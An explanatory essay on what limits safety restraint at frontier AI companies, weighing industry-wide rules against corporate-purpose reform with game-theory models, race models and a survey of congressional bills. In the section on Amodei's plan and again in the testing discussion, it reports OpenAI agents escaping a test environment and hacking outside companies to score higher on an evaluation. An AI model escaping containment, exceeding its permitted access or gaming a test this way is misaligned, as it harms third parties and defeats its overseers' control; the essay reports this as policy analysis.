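# Industry-wide rules or corporate-purpose reform: two routes to restraint at AI companies

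## Why an AI company might not hold back

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes conclude that their next product would be safer if they spent longer on it. But delay costs money, and the company may fall behind its competitors. People who study the industry disagree about what keeps AI companies from being more careful. Some point to competition, while others point to company law and the investors who hold power under it. The disagreement matters because a law that fixes one problem may not fix the other.

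The dispute mostly concerns frontier developers, the companies that train some of the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The leaders of such a company might believe that a delay would make their next model safer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes something like this. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones of that time. Current models go wrong in ways that researchers can study, and in his view an extra year or two of work on alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend), before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. Accepting such a delay would be a form of restraint, which here means giving up speed, revenue or capability to lower a risk that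 a company's AI poses to others.

Staff at the companies tend to blame their rivals for the lack of restraint. If one developer waits, its customers can buy a better model elsewhere, and its engineers can leave to work on more advanced systems. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", that asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signatories acknowledged that no company could realistically slow down alone.

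Investors may also keep a company from holding back, since they can withhold the money for its next model or, where they have the votes, replace its managers. *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes the law professor Ann Lipton as saying that whatever social impulses Anthropic's leaders have, the real constraint on them is that the company needs money. Directors may owe their shareholders a legal duty that rules out an expensive delay, or may believe that they do.

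Companies can still show some restraint despite these obstacles. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first large stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and secure its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It is therefore more useful to ask how much a company can hold back, and which obstacle sets that limit.

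### The constraint that binds

A company usually faces several limits at once, and only the tightest one, called the binding constraint, affects what it does. Loosening a limit therefore changes the company's conduct only if that limit is the binding one.

Suppose the law lets a company spend up to 10 units a year on safety, counting the sales it gives up by waiting. If it spent more, a shareholder could sue the directors and win. Competition sets a tighter limit. If the company spends more than 6, it loses so many customers to its rivals that it cannot pay for its next model, so it spends 6. If the legislature then raises the legal limit to 20, the company still spends 6, because its customers are as ready to leave as before. But if a new rule makes every rival spend more too, and the competitive limit rises to 9, the company can spend 9.

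With the numbers reversed, the company could spend 10 before competition hurt it, but its directors would lose in court if they spent more than 6. Easing competition would then not let the company spend any more, but changing company law would let it spend up to 10.

The general form is short. Let *W* be the restraint that the managers want, *L* the most that the law allows and *C* the most that competition allows. The company's actual restraint is then

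*R* = min(*W*, *L*, *C*).

If *L* and *C* are both 8 and the managers want more, raising either one alone leaves *R* at 8. Someone who tried the two reforms separately would conclude that neither works, even though they would have worked together. Even when one reform helps, its effect is limited. In the first example, relief from competition cannot take the company past 10 unless the law also changes.

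And *W* may be the smallest of the three. If the managers want to spend only 3, neither the law nor competition is holding them back, and permission to spend more would change nothing. Only compulsion or different managers would help. This makes executives' explanations hard to rely on, since a manager who wants little restraint has every reason to blame rivals or shareholders for the lack of it.

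The model is crude. Real limits are blurred because costs mount gradually and legal risks are matters of probability. The three numbers can also depend on one another, and Anthropic offers a possible example. In February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. According to Semafor, one executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense with competitors "blazing ahead". That could simply mean that *C* was low. But the policy document, which PC Gamer quoted, contains a different argument: if careful developers stop, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones lose the chance to do safety research on advanced models. A manager who accepts this would not want a long pause alone, even with money to spare. In that case the rivals' conduct lowers *W*, and a rule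 that slowed them would raise both *W* and *C*.

### Directors, shareholders and the courts

Both diagnoses start from externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. If criminals use an AI model to break into a hospital's computers, the patients bear most of the harm, and the company that sold access to the model may bear little. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, described AI safety as "one giant negative externality" because a catastrophe would threaten all of humanity as well as the company responsible. A company that counts only its own gains and losses will spend less on preventing such harm than the public would want.

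Whether a company may consider anything besides profit depends partly on the law that governs the people who run it. In an ordinary corporation, the shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and oversees the business. Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for someone else's benefit. They may not enrich themselves at the company's expense, and must inform themselves before they decide. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 *Harvard Law Review* chapter, explains that directors owe this duty to the shareholders, who try to enforce it through votes and lawsuits.

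Shareholder primacy is the legal or customary principle that directors should run a company for its shareholders' financial benefit. McDonnell and Rozenshtein consider it the legal norm in at least some US states, especially Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated. On their account, it requires directors to choose profit over safety when the two conflict.

In practice, courts give directors a good deal of leeway. Under the business judgment rule, judges do not second-guess decisions that directors made on good information, in good faith and without a personal interest in the outcome. If a board hears from its engineers and then holds a model back for two months of tests because a disaster would ruin the company's name, a judge would not ask whether the tests were worth the lost sales. McDonnell and Rozenshtein accept that the rule gives safety-minded managers significant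 leeway, but they think other norms and habits still push managers towards profit. Directors have the least leeway when they openly give up shareholders' money without expecting any benefit to the company.

A claim that directors have broken their duty often belongs to the company, and the directors decide whether the company sues. The law therefore allows a shareholder to sue on the company's behalf, which is called a derivative suit. The shareholder must normally ask the board to act first, or show that asking would be pointless, and any damages go to the company. People who are exposed to the risks of the company's products but own no shares have no legal right, or standing, to bring such a suit. A public benefit corporation (PBC), the form that both Anthropic and OpenAI have adopted, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the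 company affects and a stated public benefit.

The duty to shareholders probably has most force when someone offers to buy the whole company. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by the directors' advisers that, according to Gadinis, refusing it would have breached their fiduciary duty, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police public debate. But a sale is an unusual event, and courts examine it more closely than everyday management, so the Twitter example does not show that directors must release a model on schedule.

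### Customers, investors and legal duty

Competition for customers, pressure from investors, and legal duty are three pressures that work in different ways, though people often treat them as one. One way to distinguish them is to imagine removing one and seeing what pressure remains.

An AI company owned entirely by its founder would still have to sell its models against competitors' models. In an Associated Press story on Anthropic republished by ABC News, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University asked whether American companies would rethink their guardrails as they face Chinese models that will probably answer any question. This competition leaves little room for caution. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's paragraph on the delay, in which he put the US lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

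Competition can also push companies towards responsible practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a race to the top, while granting that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real". The mechanism is plausible for practices that recruits notice and that cost little to copy, but it seems less likely to persuade a rival to give up months of sales.

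Directors' fiduciary duties do not depend on competition. The directors of a monopoly would owe the same duties as any other directors, and a shareholder could still sue them. Antitrust law does concern competition, and Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warned that fear of antitrust action may deter AI companies from cooperating on safety. Changing directors' duties would not remove that legal obstacle to restraint.

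Whether investor pressure comes from the market or from the law is disputed. It looks like a market force because investors put their money where they expect the best return, and nobody can oblige them to fund a cautious company. But much of their influence comes from the legal rights attached to shares, chiefly the right to vote and so to remove directors.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* retells an argument by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about how those rights can weaken a company's scruples. A bidder offers to buy a well-behaved company at a premium, planning to make it more profitable by behaving worse. Each small shareholder may dislike the plan but sells anyway, knowing that one holding will not decide the matter. Boards that see this coming drop their scruples first, to keep control. The threat works only because whoever buys the shares gets the votes, and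 the law lets companies arrange votes differently, as Anthropic has done. Its founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and a trust with no financial stake in the company elects most of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public.

OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 suggests that investors, employees and suppliers can put pressure on an AI company's board without having a vote. OpenAI's investors had no vote over the nonprofit board that dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that he returned four days later, after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors. Most of the directors who had removed him were on their way out. Microsoft, a supplier as well as an investor, had offered jobs to staff who threatened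 to leave. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* uses the term "superstakeholders" for employees and suppliers with large stakes in a company's future profits, and treats them as a greater danger to an AI company's mission than its ordinary shareholders.

Investors can also put pressure on Anthropic despite its voting arrangement. Its employees hold an estimated $232 billion of its shares, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that if safety decisions hurt profits, the share price will react and investors will have reason to press the company. Anthropic will probably also need more money from investors. It had $131 billion on hand in October 2026 and roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

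It seems best, then, to distinguish two kinds of investor pressure. Investors can vote directors out because company law gives them that power, and a legislature could change the law. They can also refuse to provide new money, and they would keep that power under almost any reform of directors' duties. This second pressure is strongest on companies that must keep raising capital to remain competitive.

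### Two families of reform

People who think competition is the main thing keeping AI companies from holding back favour common rules, meaning legal requirements that apply to all competing developers at once. Amodei has proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, place outside evaluators inside each company, and limit the pace of development. Under such rules, a company can hold back further before losing ground, because its competitors must slow down too. The rules can also compel managers who don't want to slow down.

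Those who blame company law and the investors it empowers favour purpose reform, which means changing the law on what a company is for, whom its directors owe duties to, or who can enforce those duties. A mild version gives willing directors more freedom to put safety before profit. A stronger one gives people other than shareholders a seat on the board or a right to sue, which could also push unwilling directors to do so.

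Industry-wide rules and corporate-purpose reform can be combined. McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest that regulators might apply lighter supervision to companies with stronger safety governance or, at the extreme, allow only those companies to develop AI.

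## The case for rules that bind every competitor

The argument for common rules holds even if AI executives are careful and sincerely want to slow down. A company that slows down alone loses ground to rivals who keep building much the same technology, so its sacrifice makes the public only a little safer.

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic made a similar argument in a June 2026 essay. They warned that AI systems may soon design and train their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement (Fortune, 2026). *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes their view that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" and do little else. They wrote that a slowdown that let the least cautious developers catch up "could leave everyone less safe". But they said Anthropic would expect to slow down or pause if the other developers at or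 near the frontier verifiably did the same.

Felstead adds that each developer may believe it is more careful than its competitors and so should keep going. To illustrate how little appeals to conscience achieve, he cites the 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, asked every AI company to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no company paused. Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow. He may be right, but the letter is weak evidence for his explanation, since Amodei, for one, thinks a pause made little sense at the time.

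### A game with two companies

A small game shows how two companies that would both prefer a slower race can end up in a fast one. Each company chooses whether to be careful with its next model or rush it. The numbers are invented and represent each company's earnings, with A's first.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 8, 8 | 4, 11 |
| **A rushes** | 11, 4 | 6, 6 |

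If B is careful, A earns 8 by being careful and 11 by rushing. If B rushes, A earns 4 by being careful and 6 by rushing. A therefore earns more by rushing, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both rush and earn 6 each, though each would have earned 8 if both had been careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose a regulator fines any company that rushes. Rushing gains a company 3 if its rival is careful and 2 if its rival rushes, so a fine above 3 that is certain to be imposed makes care the better choice whatever the rival does. With a fine of 2.5, a company still gains by rushing if its rival is careful but loses by rushing if its rival rushes, so one company rushes and the other holds back.

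Regulators don't catch every company that rushes. If a company that rushes pays the fine *F* with probability *p*, it expects to lose *pF*, so the fine must exceed 3/*p* to deter rushing. With a one-in-four chance of paying, the fine must be above 12, which is more than either company earns anywhere in the table. A company cannot pay more than it has, so a regulator cannot always make up for weak enforcement with larger fines. This is a reason to put inspectors inside the companies, since they would raise *p*.

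A change in company law can have the same effect as the fine. Suppose each company that rushes does 10 units of harm to the public. The law requires directors to count this harm at a weight *w*, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means treating it as the company's own loss. Against a careful rival, rushing is then worth 11 − 10*w* to the directors and care is worth 8, so they prefer care when *w* exceeds 0.3. Against a rushing rival, rushing is worth 6 − 10*w* and care is worth 4, so they prefer care when *w* exceeds 0.2. A purpose duty that applies to both companies is itself a common rule, and if it sets the weight above 0.3 and directors obey it, both companies are careful and each earns 8.

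If only one company adopts the duty, it does much worse. Its directors choose care while its rival rushes, and the company earns 4. If investors demand at least 5, they will stop funding the company or, where they have the votes, replace its directors. These investors would be satisfied if the duty also bound the rival, because the company would then earn 8.

This calculation assumes that each company causes its own harm. Advocates of common rules are often concerned about a catastrophe that a single reckless developer could cause. If the same 10 units of harm occur whenever at least one company rushes, a director whose rival is rushing cannot prevent them. That director compares 6 − 10*w* with 4 − 10*w*, and rushing scores higher at any weight. Against a careful rival, care still scores higher once *w* passes 0.3, so conscientious directors will hold back, but only if they trust the other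 company to do the same. Anthropic's conditional offer to pause fits this case. A fine is more reliable here, because a company that rushes pays it whether or not its own restraint would have prevented the harm.

### What makes a race more dangerous

Unlike the two-company game, the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how the number of competitors and the gaps in capability between them affect the risks they take. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is a random number between 0 and *µ*, and each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins. Its project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

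A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e*, or enmity, is how much the team minds losing to a rival. The larger *µ* is, the more the race depends on skill. When *µ* is small, a team can gain a lot by skimping on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues worked out the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team gains by departing alone. The simplest case is one in which no team knows anybody's capability, even its own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and its project would now be riskier if it did, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance at

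*s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. More teams and more enmity both make for less safety.

The results change when teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take the risks, and *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins and its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up. With a lead of *Δ*, it chooses *s* = *Δ*/*e* or complete safety, whichever is lower, so a leader with a close rival takes the most risk. For *µ* = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

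| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two teams, *e* = 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **Five teams, *e* = 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| **Two teams, *e* = 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **Five teams, *e* = 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In every row of the table, the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities, which weakens the case that openness alone will calm a race. Adding teams raises the risk throughout the table, but not everywhere in the model. When each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams lowers the risk, because the winner is then less likely to be one of the weak teams that cut corners.

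The percentages aren't forecasts, because they come from a model with a single finish line, where safety always slows a team down and no customer or court rewards caution. Armstrong and colleagues discussed mergers, joint projects, trust-building and agreements between teams as remedies, but did not conclude that governments must regulate. OpenAI adopted a remedy of this sort in 2018, when it pledged to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to building advanced AI before it did.

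*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could perform a wide range of mental tasks at or beyond human level. In the model, each company divides scarce resources between speed and safety, and when the industry's resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of companies, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. If so, executives could ask for regulation while spending billions on the race without contradicting themselves.

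In the same model, restraint by a single company also has some value. If one company can credibly commit to a slower and safer course, its competitors should slow down too, because a slower rival is easier to keep up with, which leaves them more to spend on safety. This depends on companies being able to adjust their speed by degrees. It doesn't happen in the two-company game, where there are only two speeds and rushing is always the better choice. Making the commitment credible is hard. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and a rival that had slowed down because of that pledge would have regretted it. A promise that outsiders could enforce in court might be more convincing, which is a point in favour of purpose reform.

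In the model, common rules that limit computing power always delay AGI, but in a market with few companies they can also make its arrival more dangerous, because each company then has less to spend on safety.

### When rivals can cooperate without a regulator

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, accepted that competition could push safety down, and asked when companies could avoid this by themselves. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. Suppose a company thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p*. On their account it is rational for the company to be careful too if

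*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*,

where *a* is its payoff if both are careful, *b* if it alone is careful, *c* if it alone rushes and *d* if both rush. Cooperation is therefore easier when trust (*p*) is high, when the companies gain more from joint care, when a lone careful company loses less, when a lone rusher gains less, and when a race between them would be worse for both.

In the two-company game, no amount of trust makes care the better choice, because a company earns more by rushing whether its rival is careful (11 rather than 8) or rushes too (6 rather than 4). But if a scandal or a lawsuit cut the lone rusher's earnings from 11 to 7, care would be the better choice for any company that put the chance of its rival being careful above two-thirds. Giving companies accurate information about one another may be part of the remedy. Askell and colleagues recommended correcting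 false beliefs about rivals' interests, doing joint research on safety, increasing outside oversight and rewarding companies that meet safety standards.

Repeating the game also makes restraint easier to sustain. Suppose the companies play the original game every year, and each stays careful until the other rushes, then rushes every year after that. A company that rushes first gains 3 that year and loses 2 in every later year. If it values each year at a fraction *δ* of the year before, staying careful is the better choice when 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*) is greater than 3, or *δ* is above 0.6. Many companies are probably that patient. However, each must be able to see what the other is doing, and neither can expect a last round.

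People disagree about whether AI development has a last round. Askell and colleagues thought it might be an endless race to stay ahead, and doubted that being first is always an advantage, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research. They also warned that very rapid progress would make the race more like a single round. Such progress could come from recursive self-improvement, which Amodei believes is starting to happen across the industry.

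Evidence from other industries suggests that self-regulation works better with a government regulator behind it, though the sample is small. Askell and colleagues contrast the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators inspect one another's plants, with Responsible Care, a similar programme in the chemicals industry. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, possibly in part because of its agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a government agency that can punish offenders. Drug companies, like AI companies, profit from reaching the market early, and Askell and colleagues think regulation, liability and customer pressure keep them from racing to the bottom on safety.

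### Amodei's plan and the race to the top

Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed one step a company can take alone and two that it cannot. He gave two reasons for urgency. The first was that AI progress had sped up, which he attributes to AI's growing role in building AI. The second was an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and, according to Axios, hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

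On its own, Anthropic promised outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that the evaluators can check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Next, Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, he wants democratic governments to seek an understanding with authoritarian ones, since rivals abroad could otherwise keep advancing.

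His case against relying on unilateral steps is largely commercial. He wrote that a race to the bottom, "spurred by commercial incentives", can make AI's risks more acute, whereas coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work while letting them keep their commercial advantage and the United States keep its lead. Some kinds of coordination also need government support because they are legally difficult for rivals to arrange. Even on the evaluators, he called on governments to make other companies match Anthropic, and his later legislative proposal would do that.

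Yet Amodei also believes in the race to the top, in which companies adopt a rival's responsible practices to avoid losing recruits. Amodei says that companies can also copy the safety techniques a rival publishes, and that customers and the media sometimes put similar pressure on companies. Amodei also says that people underestimate these forces because they are decentralised.

If these forces are strong enough, they make mandates unnecessary. Let *t* be the value of the customers and staff who move from a rushing company to a careful one. In the two-company game, if one company is careful and the other rushes, the careful one then earns 4 + *t* and the other earns 11 − *t*. Once *t* exceeds 3, care is the better choice whatever the rival does, so the race to the top has the same effect as a fine above 3. The dispute is about how large *t* is.

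There is some evidence that rivals do follow. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) records that on the day Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman replied that independent evaluators with employee-like access were "a great idea, and we will do the same". CA23 (2026), a pseudonymous critic of Anthropic, grants in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. But Altman also wrote that OpenAI had been discussing for weeks the need to pace development, and the July incident gave OpenAI its own reasons to act. His reply shows one chief executive matching another's public promise, but not that recruits or customers influenced the decision.

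The evidence about recruits is mainly Amodei's own account, and he has an interest in it being true. The recruits may also overstate how much a practice influenced them when they write to other companies, since they do so at his request. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" plainly care about safety, but they turned to the government. They would have had less need to do so if they had thought that changing employers could reward companies for restraint.

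Pressure from customers seems even weaker. Askell and colleagues pointed out that buyers find it hard to judge how safe an AI system is, and that much of the harm from an unsafe one would fall on other people. A bank will pay extra for a model that keeps its records private, but it has much less reason to pay for one that refuses to help a stranger design a weapon.

A rival can also copy the form of a practice without much of its substance. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei about commercial incentives but expects little from evaluators unless a government requires them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because the government insists. He predicts that evaluators who earn a fraction of what the engineers beside them earn will either apply for jobs at the company or be no match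 for it. Karpf also objects that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and he doesn't want the industry to design its own regulation.

The race to the top is also strongest when the most careful company leads. Amodei admits this creates a tension, because a company that stays ahead speeds up the whole field. CA23 predicts that Anthropic will end up less than a month ahead, which would leave it little lead to give up.

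So far the race to the top seems strong enough to spread practices that are visible and fairly easy to adopt, such as admitting evaluators, so the case for mandating those is weaker. There is much less sign that it can spread long delays. Anthropic's six-week training delay is a harder test of the race to the top than admitting evaluators was, because a rival that matched it would give up weeks of progress. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is more hopeful. In a statement reproduced in *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026), he wrote that he expects voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace, though only "until shared safety bars are established".

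## What common rules would require, and when rivals may agree on them

A shared safety bar like the one Pachocki has in mind needs a measurable standard, someone to check whether companies meet it, and a consequence for those that don't. Members of Congress have proposed several such rules, but none had become law by early December 2026. Companies could also adopt some rules by agreement, though US antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree on.

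### Tests, standards, liability and limits on pace

| Rule | What it measures | Who checks | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tests before release** | A model's dangerous abilities and behaviour | The company, a private auditor or a government agency | An official delays or blocks the release |
| **Safety standards** | Whether the company's precautions reach a fixed level | Auditors or inspectors | The company pays a fine or must fix the fault |
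| **Liability** | The harm done and, usually, the care taken | A court | The company compensates the victims |
| **Limits on pace** | Growth in capability, or in inputs such as computing power | An agency with access to the company's records | The agency orders the company to stop |

A duty to test produces only information unless the law also defines which results are unacceptable or lets an official decide. Companies use new models internally before they sell them, so tests just before public release would probably come too late to prevent an incident like the July escape of OpenAI's agents.

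How well required testing works also depends on who runs the tests. OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation would have private assessors test models under the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that such a requirement would be effective only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release. It adds that because there are only about five frontier developers, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones. A private assessor has some reason to please a client it hopes will hire it again.

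Safety standards also raise the question of who should write them. If each company writes its own, an auditor can only check whether the company kept its promises, and a company that promised little will pass. Self-written standards also do little about competition, because a careful company still has to worry that its rivals have set themselves easier targets. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups asked that the government, rather than the companies, set binding standards. But researchers still have no reliable way to measure whether a model is aligned, so an agency might have to write some standards before it knew what they should require.

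Liability avoids that difficulty because nobody has to specify the right precautions in advance. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and a delay that costs the company $400 million would halve that chance. The delay would prevent $500 million of expected harm, so a company that had to pay for all the harm would choose to wait. But if the company would go bankrupt after paying $60 billion, the delay would save it only $300 million in expected damages, and it would release the model on time. Liability is therefore weakest for the largest disasters, the ones advocates of common rules worry about most.

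The standard of fault matters too. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei says AI companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they obeyed safety regulations. A victim would then have to show that the company was careless, which is hard when few people outside the industry know what careful development looks like. Amodei doesn't think liability is enough without regulation, and Mowshowitz agrees.

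Limits on pace address competition most directly, but they are the hardest to define. An inspector can measure computing power, but better algorithms let a company achieve more with the same amount. Capability would be a more relevant measure, but it has no agreed unit.

### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence for each advanced model. The other two, the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, differ mainly in how much they leave to the companies.

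The FRONTIER Act began as H.R. 9925, a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic), according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Operations used in any later substantial modification also counted, so a company could not stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the duties, which grew with the developer's size: publishing a description of each model, managing risks under a written framework, undergoing independent audits and reporting incidents. The government could suspend a model's development or deployment.

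In return, the July bill would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, as the Foundation for American Innovation explains. Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new bill, though Trahan says she is still talking to him. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three because it contains no binding federal safety standards. Independent organisations, not government staff, would evaluate the models.

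The effect of such audits depends on the penalty for violations. An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan set the penalty at $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. For a company that spends billions on computing power, that is too little to affect whether it releases a model, even if it is certain to be caught. The power to block the release would deter the company far more.

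The SAFE AI Act goes further. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November and a draft text on 2 December. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which suits cases like the July hacking, where nobody at the company told the agents to attack.

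According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act is also the first bill to address the pace of development directly. CAISI could require a company to state and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to development. It could also require a specified level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The draft leaves the limits to officials, whose decisions would determine how much it slows the industry.

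Hashim and colleagues see delay as the bill's main weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill tomorrow, those measures would take effect in June 2028. Amodei warned in September about the next 6 to 12 months.

None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws, a change from earlier proposals. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would have overridden state AI laws while imposing a duty of care on developers. Anthropic's draft, which leaked in October, would have overridden some of them. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs calling the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling". A stricter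 state law need not give any company an advantage over its competitors, because it can bind every company that sells in that state, but companies would have to follow several sets of rules.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's November essay lists five elements he thinks a federal law should contain: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace frontier development more generally. The speed limit, the most unusual of the five, would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build its successor.

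Suppose one generation of models takes 180 days to build the next, which takes 90 days to build another, and so on, with the time halving at every step. Without a required wait, any number of generations would arrive within 360 days. If each new model first had to wait 90 days, ten generations would take at least 900 days. The wait matters little while a generation takes a year to build, but it matters more as development speeds up.

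Developers could get around the required wait by having staff keep using the previous model for research. They might also release a series of models, each a little stronger than the last, so that none counts as "much stronger". To prevent this, the law would need a measure of strength that adds up the small steps.

Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait as an experiment. The gap between that and an industry-wide wait of 60 to 90 days is weak evidence that competition sets the tighter limit on the company, because a first trial would probably be shorter than a permanent rule anyway.

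Anthropic's lobbying has not always matched these principles. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October. The bill would have let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators, whom the companies could pay, would have had 72 hours to report such a risk.

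In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged that draft much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it already was. The word "imminent" is a real obstacle, because a model that could help someone design a weapon next year may pose no imminent risk on the day of its release. In November, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly be a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. This was a considerable move from a draft that overrode some state laws, and it came after heavy criticism.

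### OpenAI's proposal to limit how far AI may exceed people

On 30 November, the day Amodei announced Anthropic's training delay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on how far their systems may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limit would rise over time, but a company could pass each stage only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

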